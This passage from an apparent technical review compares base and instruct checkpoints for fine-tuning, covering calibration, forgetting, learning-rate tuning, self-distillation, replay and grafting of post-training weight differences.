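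An instruct checkpoint can also look well calibrated just because the test is easy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's confidence averaged about 90% in all three of Proskurina and colleagues' tests, which was fairly close to its 82% accuracy on easy school science questions but far above its 68% on MMLU. The base checkpoint's confidence was about 49%, much too low for the science questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found what they call an ownership bias. They showed models the same question and answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. ECE was also 10 to 26 points higher. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2 and on open-ended questions and mathematics problems.

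This need not conflict with the finding that post-trained models often drop a correct answer when the user objects, because here the user doesn't object and the model only has to rate an answer it is given.

The remedy needs no training. The software puts the model's answer in a new user message and asks how likely it is to be correct. Some overconfidence remains, since the ratings of four mutually exclusive options still added up to between 135% and 243% on average, compared with 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers. The improvement was small for some models, such as the larger Llama when it stated a percentage. Part of the effect may come from wording, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

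### Why post-training makes models overconfident

One proposed cause of overconfidence is the reward model used in reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are correct. A model trained to raise its reward will learn to sound certain.

Preference training can also hurt calibration by concentrating probability on one answer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls this preference collapse. For example, if people prefer one of two reasonable answers 60% of the time, a model trained on their choices may assign nearly all the probability to that answer.

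Neither explanation accounts for all of the lost calibration, because SFT alone already causes overconfidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA after each stage of post-training. ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning, so most of the error was present before any training on preferences or rewards.

The SFT loss, −log p for each answer token, helps explain this. Raising the token's probability p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the model was already choosing the right token. Training can therefore keep raising confidence after accuracy has stopped improving.

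A developer who starts from a base checkpoint and adds general instruction data can lose a lot of calibration or very little, depending on the dataset. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on three general instruction datasets. Llama 3 8B's ECE on MMLU was 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after a Tülu 3 mixture and 0.038 after OpenHermes.

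### Using the base checkpoint to correct the instruct one

A developer can let the instruct checkpoint write the answer and use the base checkpoint to judge how likely it is. This is the simpler version of Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal. The software gives the base checkpoint the question x and the instruct checkpoint's answer y, then averages the probabilities of the answer's T tokens:

confidence = (1/T) Σ P_base(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

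The instruct checkpoint's answer doesn't change. The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last column shows temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled examples:

| Instruct model and test | Its own probabilities | BaseCal | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
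| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.130 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.074 |

BaseCal removed most of the calibration error on TriviaQA, but only about half of it on Natural Questions. Temperature scaling did better in 12 of Tan and colleagues' 15 comparisons across five datasets. But it needs labelled answers, and the constant it fits may not suit other data. When Tan and colleagues fitted the constant on one dataset and applied it to another, ECE rose by about 9 points on average.

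Running two models takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a single linear layer to convert the instruct checkpoint's final internal states into those of the base checkpoint. The base's output layer then turns the converted states into probabilities. This method was nearly as accurate as running the whole base model, and its average ECE didn't rise on unfamiliar datasets. The result suggests that much of the information needed for good calibration remains in the model after post-training.

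Tan and colleagues didn't test BaseCal on models fine-tuned for a specialized domain. It might work less well there, because the base checkpoint could give a low probability to a correct answer that the specialized model learned only during fine-tuning.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied stated confidence instead. In each base checkpoint, they computed a direction separating high from low stated confidence, much as Du and colleagues did for refusal. They then added it to or subtracted it from the matching instruct checkpoint's internal states. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average stated confidence was 87.8% without this change, and they could move it anywhere from 11.4% to 95.8%. The same method worked in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

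The transfer experiment doesn't fully support Miao and Ungar's conclusion that instruct checkpoints may still contain a good confidence signal that they fail to express. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the direction for stated confidence was almost unrelated to the direction that predicted whether the model would be right. Transferring the stated-confidence direction between checkpoints shows that it still controls how much confidence the model states, but a developer also needs to know how much to adjust that confidence for each question.

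Their full method uses a probe to predict accuracy and then adjusts the stated confidence to match. On mathematics problems, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral. The method needs a separate run to obtain the confidence score, because the two signals pointed in opposite directions when a model was asked to solve a problem and rate itself in the same response.

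### Does good calibration survive domain fine-tuning?

No study seems to have fine-tuned the base and instruct checkpoints of one model on the same domain data and compared their calibration afterwards. The closest comparison comes from two separate studies. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, started from the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. Both used LoRA on the same five sets of short questions, and each tested a method for improving calibration. The table gives the ECE in percentage points:

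| Dataset | Base, standard LoRA | Base, DALorRA | Instruct, standard LoRA | Instruct, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 17.0 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 8.9 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 13.8 | 3.3 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4 | 5.6 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| BoolQ | 8.7 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

With standard LoRA, models fine-tuned from the base checkpoint have an average ECE of 13.1 points, compared with 14.5 for those fine-tuned from the instruct checkpoint. ECE is lower from the base checkpoint on every dataset, but the gap is small enough that differences in Llama version or training settings could explain it. Accuracy was similar in the two studies, and the fine-tuned models' average confidence must have been roughly 95% or more in both.

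The base checkpoint's advantage may be slightly larger on unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the model built from the base checkpoint had an ECE of 14.5 on ARC-Challenge and 10.8 on ARC-Easy, while the model built from the instruct checkpoint had 18.0 and 13.5. These figures still come from two different studies, so they can't show that the starting point caused the difference.

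Wang and colleagues found that training on examples the model already knows contributes most to overconfidence. They sorted the OpenBookQA training questions by whether the instruct checkpoint could already answer them, then trained it on different mixtures of known and unknown questions. When it trained on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions both rose together.

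However, Kaplan and colleagues found that unknown facts are also the ones that make a model forget or confuse what it already knows. Removing the known examples isn't a reliable solution either, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps both kinds of example and limits confidence only on those that match the model's existing knowledge. The version in the table does this with label smoothing. Standard SFT sets the target probability for the correct token to 1. A typical smoothing rate of 0.1 lowers the target to just over 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens, so training no longer pushes the model's confidence towards 100%.

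Applying label smoothing to all the data can also help. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, it cut Gemma 2 2B's ECE on MMLU from 0.341 to 0.020 after fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 mixture, with almost no change in accuracy. It helped less in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that label smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested.

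Zhang and colleagues' method, DALorRA, changes LoRA instead. A LoRA update of rank 8 is the sum of eight simpler updates, and DALorRA learns a probability of switching each one on. To answer a question, it averages the predictions of ten random combinations. Testing took six to eight times as long as with standard LoRA. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE reductions of up to 84% with another probabilistic version of LoRA, which takes about 1.2 times as long to train.

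Both methods in the table lowered ECE by about 9 or 10 points on average, while the base and instruction-tuned starts differed by 1.4 points. The evidence covers only short questions with a few possible answers and models with about 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether a base start helps a specialized model that writes reports or summaries.

### Can confidence still identify the wrong answers?

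An overconfident model can still be useful if it gives its right answers higher confidence scores than its wrong ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this ordering before and after fine-tuning for 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and mathematics) and 12 ways of scoring confidence. The ordering became worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, which the paper interprets as a sign that the effect of fine-tuning is unpredictable.

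This almost even split may be misleading. Some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, measure uncertainty, so a high value should count as low confidence. For all 18 pairs of model and task, the reported change for average token entropy is nearly the exact opposite of that for average token probability. This suggests the study didn't reverse the uncertainty scores before testing them. If so, some of the reported losses are really gains.

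When confidence was measured by average token probability alone, fine-tuning improved the ordering in 13 of the 18 pairs. Four of the five declines were on GSM8K. Fine-tuning may therefore often make confidence scores better at picking out mistakes, even while it pushes them too high. The study didn't compare base and instruct versions of the same model, so it can't show which starting point preserves the ordering better.

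### When to send a case to a person

Calibration matters most when software acts on the confidence score. It matters much less if a person checks every answer anyway.

Suppose an insurer uses a specialized model to code claims. Having an employee check a claim costs $5, and an uncaught mistake costs $100 on average. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − confidence) × $100 > $5

so the software should send every claim with less than 95% confidence to an employee. If 700 of 1,000 claims score above 95% and the model is well calibrated, no more than about 35 of those 700 should be wrong. But if the model is overconfident and only 85% of them are right, 105 mistakes get through. They cost an average of $15 per claim, so the insurer would have saved money by checking all 700.

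The insurer can test the fine-tuned model on past claims with known codes instead of relying on the raw score. It can then choose the cutoff above which no more than 5% of the model's answers were wrong, even if that cutoff is 99.8%. This works with either starting point, as long as the model generally gives correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. The test needs enough claims to measure the error rate precisely. With 200 claims above the cutoff and a true error rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

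The cutoff may stop working when the claims change. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with standard LoRA on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions. Its ECE was 9.8 points on similar questions but 32.5 on college chemistry and 38.4 on college physics. An insurer that adds a new type of policy should therefore send all claims on that policy to employees until it has enough checked cases to set a new cutoff.

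## How much of the loss comes from the training recipe?

The training recipe often causes most of the loss. Fine-tuning an instruct checkpoint with a lower learning rate and smaller batches can prevent 80% or more of the average loss in general abilities, and the model still learns the new task about as well. Instruction following is harder to protect, and on one legal task even well-tuned SFT caused a large loss.

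A poorly chosen learning rate can make an instruct checkpoint forget how to follow instructions, and a developer who blames the checkpoint may switch to the base unnecessarily. Reports of heavy losses are still common. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. Such averages don't show how much of the loss a gentler training recipe would have prevented.

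### Similar gains, very different losses

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested this directly. They reran experiments from two earlier papers that had blamed SFT itself for forgetting, then changed only the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. The lower learning rates were a fifth or a tenth of the higher ones. The table shows the change in percentage points on the new task and on a set of general tests:

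| Model and new task | Higher rate: new task | Higher rate: general | Lower rate: new task | Lower rate: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool calls | +26.1 | −10.7 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 |

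The gentler recipe prevented 81% to 100% of the loss in general ability. On tool calls, it averaged one fewer correct answer on a 97-question test. The largest shortfall was 4.4 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on IFEval-style instructions. On MMLU, the gentler recipe did better on both general ability and the target task.

All of these models are instruct checkpoints, although Joshi and colleagues call them "base". The experiments therefore show how much of an instruct checkpoint's loss is avoidable, but not whether a base checkpoint would have done better.

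A developer who chose the tool-calling model by its tool-calling score alone would pick the one that lost 10.7 points. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights moved, but neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others, so the developer has to test the old abilities.

### What the average hides

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool calls and American bar exam questions. They tried seven learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, always with two passes over the data and three random seeds. They measured nine general abilities and picked the settings with the highest sum of

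(gain on the new task) + (change in the average general score)

For chemistry, the chosen SFT settings gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Choosing the settings for chemistry alone would have gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1.

But that loss of 1.4 is an average over abilities that moved in opposite directions. The IFEval score fell from 73.3 to 64.2, while the programming score rose from 60.1 to 65.9. IFEval was 65.8 after training on tool calls and 50.4 after training on the bar exam data, which also lowered the score on a mathematics test from 72.3 to 52.9. The paper's claim of "little to no forgetting" fits the averages for the first two tasks much better than it fits instruction following, a main reason to start from an instruct checkpoint.

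Scores fell most on tests where the model has to write an answer. At the highest learning rate, these scores fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. In the tool-calling run that lost 10.7 points on average, MMLU fell by 1.3 points while IFEval fell by 33.

Tuning for retention doesn't require testing every setting. Joshi and colleagues also tried a search that starts with the smallest batch size and a mid-range learning rate, and lowers the rate whenever the general average drops by more than two points. It tested four settings per task instead of 21, found the best ones for chemistry and tool calls, and came within 2.7 points of the best sum for the bar exam.

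### Why unfamiliar answers cause more forgetting

SFT minimizes −log p for each answer token, which pushes up the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.1 for a token the model gives 90% probability and 0.99 for one it gives 1%. Answers the model didn't generate contain many tokens it gives low probability, including connecting words unrelated to the new skill. The same weights also produce the model's other behaviour, so large changes to them tend to alter that too. FINCH relies on a similar link between high loss and large weight changes.

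If the model writes the training answers itself, the pushes cancel on average:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right side is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Of course, a model learns nothing new from answers that cause no change. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this with a method called SDFT. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it also sees an example of a good answer. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the answer the student has just written:

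L = Σ KL( p(· | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the question, c is the example and y is the student's answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right tool call 42% of the time without an example and every time with one, so the model given an example can act as a teacher for the same model without one. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that this teacher stays closer to the original model's behaviour than a model trained by SFT does, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

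SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in the prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than SFT on chemistry questions, but it did 4 points better at 7 billion parameters and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

### SFT against self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues concluded that SDFT learns new skills with much less forgetting. However, they chose the settings for each competing method by its score on the new task, which is exactly the practice that Joshi and colleagues criticize. With both methods tuned for gain and retention together, the difference on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much smaller:

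| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: general loss | SDFT: gain | SDFT: general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool calls | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT has a clear advantage only on the bar exam. Among settings that lost no more than 3 points of general ability there, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps a developer who can only do a few trial runs. But it didn't preserve instruction following any better than SFT. Its IFEval scores after the three tasks were 57.7, 60.6 and 50.0, lower than SFT's on the first two and about the same on the third.

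The extra computation and training time are moderate. Joshi and colleagues estimate that training takes 1.9 times as much computation as SFT, while Shenfeld and colleagues report about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that a related method, SDPO, combined learning and retention better than GRPO. But in *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and found that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes made models collapse completely. They trace this to a feedback loop in which the student picks up the teacher's quirks and the updated teacher reinforces them.

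### A worked case: the Panasonic manuals

In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) built two sets of multiple-choice questions from 906 Panasonic technical documents, one written by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and the other by Claude Opus 4.6. They then fully fine-tuned the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct checkpoint on each set with the same hyperparameters. The checkpoint scored 72.13% on MMLU before training, 72.08% after training on Claude's set and 70.87% after training on Qwen's.

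Data from Qwen's larger model caused a loss of 1.26 points, compared with 0.05 for Claude's data. This suggests that unfamiliar answers were not the main cause of forgetting, since Qwen's larger model presumably writes more like Qwen3-4B than Claude does, and its data should then have caused the smaller loss.

Data quality is one possible reason. The filters removed 43% of the question-and-answer pairs that Qwen wrote but only 0.5% of Claude's, and the remaining Qwen pairs may also have contained more errors. The sets differed in size too, with 12,557 training examples from Qwen and 25,252 from Claude, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the data. The answers were mostly just option letters, which left little room for differences in style.

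The loss may also be less general than it looks, because roughly half of the overall decline comes from one subject. Accuracy on moral scenarios, which make up 895 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, fell by 10.7 points. Bakhtiari and colleagues recommend checking whether the model had only started to format those answers differently.

Neither figure shows that the fine-tuned models were still good assistants. The drop of 1.26 points is almost the same as the MMLU drop in the tool-calling run that lost 33 points on IFEval. Bakhtiari and colleagues didn't run IFEval or tune for retention. Their LoRA recipe was evidently poor, since four ranks all left the score on the Panasonic questions within 0.3 points of where it started. They conclude that LoRA can't add knowledge, but a learning rate that was too low would produce the same result.

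### Replay: mixing old data back in

Replay mixes examples from the model's earlier training into the new training data. Developers normally use it to prevent forgetting, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay can also improve performance on the new task.

The researchers first trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from one target field. They compared replay, which mixes web text back in during fine-tuning, with a strong baseline of ordinary fine-tuning whose learning rate and number of passes had been tuned. With the best share of web text, replay matched ordinary fine-tuning on 1.87 times as many target tokens for instruction data, 1.49 times as many for mathematics and 1.09 times as many for code. Replay helped most when the target material had been rare in pretraining.

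The effect also appeared in larger models. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points. During continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on Basque, replaying web text raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2 points. These experiments measured only the new task, so they don't show how much of their earlier ability the larger models kept.

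Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pretraining data, but a model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the token that marks the start of a text, and it generated text resembling web pages, including a summary of a clinical trial and the beginning of a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and penalized changes to its predictions on the generated text, much as Kaplan and colleagues did to protect known facts.

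This penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. It worked equally well when computed on OLMo 3's public pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data was worse than no replay, probably because it taught the model another kind of text instead of preserving its old predictions.

Marek and colleagues didn't measure instruction following or refusals in this experiment, and text that resembles web pages may do little to protect either. For an instruct checkpoint, adding the model's own answers to general requests to the training data is probably safer. Shi and colleagues prevented most of the IFEval loss this way.

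### Restoring the assistant afterwards

A developer can also let the model forget and repair it later. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents and then using the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. The fine-tuned model answers general chat requests, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the original model would give at each point. "On-policy" means the model learns from answers it has just written. The teacher doesn't need any training on the internal documents.

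These are the scores, in percent, on questions about the documents and on IFEval:

| Stage | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six IFEval points still missing after mixed training, and the score on company questions also rose. The chat data in the third row was already a form of replay, since Qwen3-8B had written the answers. No proportion of chat data fully preserved the IFEval score, and neither did LoRA.

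Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on only its own saved answers, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The training updates cancel only on average, so each small batch still changes the weights a little, and the saved answers no longer match what the model would write. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write new answers while the teacher stays fixed.

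Other developers have adopted the same repair. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) applies it to an e-commerce search model because the developers had no access to the original pretraining data. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes using 200,000 general questions to recover Qwen3's abilities after training it to make recommendations.

Distillation can restore abilities that its prompts don't cover. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), distillation from an earlier version of the model recovered 81% of the losses on six benchmarks. It recovered 74–99% of the loss in extracting answers from a text, although the prompts were all mathematics or multiple-choice questions. But it also changed behaviour that didn't need repair. A developer should repeat the domain tests after distillation, especially if the domain training was meant to change how the model responds.

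This kind of repair is a reason to start from the instruct checkpoint, because the original model can serve as a teacher with the same architecture and vocabulary. A developer who starts from the base could use the matching instruct checkpoint as the teacher, but the student would have to learn assistant behaviour it never had.

### Does longer pretraining make a model fragile?

In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that longer pretraining can improve a base checkpoint but make its fine-tuned version worse. They called this catastrophic overtraining. If this holds generally, the newest open-weight models would need especially careful fine-tuning, because developers train them on far more text than older ones.

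Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to learning rates. They fine-tuned four base checkpoints of about a billion parameters on assistant conversations. When two runs reached the same training loss, the one with the higher learning rate had lost more general ability, so the extra forgetting wasn't simply a result of learning more.

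Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. Take a single weight θ with loss ½sθ², where s is the sharpness. One training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

The weight converges to zero only if the sharpness s is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that, each step overshoots by more than the last. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharp regions. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model but lets it settle in a sharper region, where the same fine-tuning step does more damage.

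Evidence from two models suggests that the falling learning rate causes the fragility under fine-tuning, rather than the number of tokens alone. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose quickly. Forgetting after fine-tuning SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say their evidence linking falling learning rates to sharpness is correlational.

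Another explanation, from Marek and colleagues, is that a small model trained for very long has no spare capacity. Their 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't learn Spanish without losing English, but one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, since Rofin and colleagues changed the amount of forgetting by changing only the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues also found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as in the 7-billion-parameter version.

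None of this shows that either starting point is more fragile. Rofin and colleagues compared pretraining checkpoints with one another, not with instruct checkpoints. Kotha and Liang suggest a third option, fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls, and ask developers to release such checkpoints.

### Which gaps between starting points came from tuned recipes?

Among the comparisons that fine-tuned both checkpoints on the same data, the training recipe is least likely to explain the result in *QED-Nano*, which tested mathematical proofs, because the base checkpoint scored badly at every learning rate tried. That sweep measured accuracy on proofs but not the retention of other abilities.

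Zhao and colleagues used one LoRA recipe for all their narrow tasks, so the differences of about one point between starting checkpoints could easily change with better settings. The comparisons on programming and how-to instructions use only one score for each starting checkpoint and dataset, so we can't tell from them how either checkpoint would have done at another learning rate. The 1.4-point difference in calibration error comes from two separate studies, so it isn't a tuned comparison either.

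The same doubt applies to many losses measured only in instruct checkpoints. Deng and colleagues used one learning rate for every model in their table experiments, and Mistral's large IFEval loss might have been smaller at a lower rate. Cao and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at one learning rate each, without searching for the settings that best preserved refusals. Some researchers now guard against this problem. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, ran SDFT at five or six learning rates before concluding that its own method was better.

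The easiest losses to avoid are those on the target task. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. A learning rate near zero would have left the model at about 31%, so SFT could have done better than 23.5%. The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-8B's loss on OJBench after training on GPT-OSS's answers. In that comparison, though, only a better recipe for the base checkpoint could narrow its gap to the untouched reasoning model.

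## Can one train on the base checkpoint and keep the instruct checkpoint's behaviour?

This is often possible. A developer can train the base checkpoint on domain data, calculate how much each weight changed, and add those changes to the instruct checkpoint. This method, called grafting, usually preserves instruction following and general ability better than training the instruct checkpoint on the same data. But a grafted model sometimes shows the trained behaviour only weakly, and there is little evidence on how many harmful requests it still refuses.

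Grafting is particularly useful for raw text, such as manuals, reports and news, because training an instruct checkpoint directly on such text makes it worse at following instructions.

### What raw text does to an instruct checkpoint

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They continued pretraining both Llama 3 8B checkpoints on about two million news articles that were new to the models.

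Before training, the instruct checkpoint followed 35.3% of the prompts in IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. This fell to 29.2% after 100 million tokens of news, 26.8% after 500 million and 22.6% after a billion. Its MMLU score rose from 63.8 to 65.5, so a knowledge exam would again not have shown the decline in instruction following.

The base checkpoint's IFEval score changed little, from 9.1% to 9.8%. Jindal and colleagues conclude that base models are less susceptible to this kind of forgetting, but the base checkpoint had little instruction-following ability to lose.

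### Adding post-training back

Post-training turned the base weights into the instruct weights, so subtracting one set from the other gives everything that post-training changed. A developer can train the base on domain text and then add this difference:

base + domain update + (instruct − base) = instruct + domain update

Adding the post-training difference to a domain-trained base model gives the same weights as adding the domain update to the instruct checkpoint, because both equal the base weights plus the two changes. For example, if one weight is 0.50 in the base checkpoint and 0.52 in the instruct checkpoint, and domain training lowers the base's weight to 0.47, then adding the post-training difference of 0.02 to 0.47 gives 0.49. Adding the domain update of −0.03 to 0.52 also gives 0.49. With LoRA, the developer doesn't need to subtract weights to get the domain update, because the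 trained LoRA matrices are the update and can be loaded onto the instruct checkpoint.

The equation is exact for the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the two sets of abilities add up. If f is one of the model's outputs and d is a small domain update, then

f(base + d) − f(base) ≈ ∇f(base) · d

f(instruct + d) − f(instruct) ≈ ∇f(instruct) · d

where ∇f describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. The update has the same effect on both checkpoints only if they respond to it in the same way. This is more plausible when the checkpoints are close together.

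Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured how close they are with

σ = Σ|base − instruct| / (Σ|base| + Σ|instruct|)

where each sum runs over the weights. Identical checkpoints have a σ of 0. Llama-3.1-8B has an average σ of 0.016, and every pair that Wu and colleagues checked was below 0.05. Because the denominator counts both checkpoints, 0.016 means that post-training changed the weights by about 3% of their typical size. That makes grafting plausible but doesn't prove that it works, since this small difference also contains everything the model learned in post-training.

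### Teaching Llama 2 Chinese

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of moving post-training between language models by arithmetic, building on earlier work that added and subtracted the effects of fine-tuning. They wanted a Llama 2 chatbot that spoke Traditional Chinese, but didn't have the human preference data Meta had used to train its chat version. So they trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text and added the difference between Meta's chat and base weights, which they named the chat vector.

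They also tried SFT on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers, with and without the chat vector. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5 judged whether answers to 1,400 sensitive prompts were safe. The last column averages the seven categories of sensitive prompt:

| How the model was built | Answer quality | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text, SFT | 6.13 | 21.4% |
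| Chat version, Chinese text, SFT | 6.46 | 7.9% |
| Base, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1% |
| Base, Chinese text, SFT, chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4% |

Combining SFT with the chat vector gave the best answers and the fewest unsafe ones. On prompts about insults, adding the chat vector cut the share of unsafe answers from 66% to 7.5%.

The first two rows also offer a rare comparison of starting points after the same Chinese training. The model built from the base gave almost three times as many unsafe answers as the one built from the chat version. This is good evidence that starting from the base carries more risk when the new training includes no special safety data. It doesn't directly compare refusals, because a model can answer a sensitive question safely without refusing it.

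Only 62.6% of the third-row model's answers to the sensitive prompts were in Chinese, which weakens that result. The chat vector had carried over some of Llama 2's tendency to answer in English. In a second Chinese model, only 20.9% of the answers were in Chinese. Halving the chat vector got that model to answer in Chinese, but the average share of unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 16.2% and answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61. When the model had already gone through Chinese SFT, half the chat vector was enough to keep the answers safe, good and in Chinese.

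Based on a Chinese exam, Huang and colleagues also report that adding the chat vector didn't erase knowledge. But the three models they compared scored between 25.9% and 27.3% on four-option questions, barely better than guessing, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

### Does instruction following come back?

Jindal and colleagues tested the same arithmetic more directly. They trained the Llama 3 8B base on the news articles and added the difference between the original instruct and base checkpoints. GSM8K has two scores here. One accepts a correct number in any format and the other requires a set format:

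| Llama 3 8B | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K, any format | GSM8K, set format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, untouched | 35.3 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Instruct, trained on a billion tokens | 22.6 | 65.5 | 51.7 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| Grafted, a billion tokens | 37.5 | 67.5 | 56.2 | 73.2 | 49.5 |

Grafting avoided the entire IFEval loss. The grafted model scored slightly higher than the untouched one, but the difference is only about one standard error.

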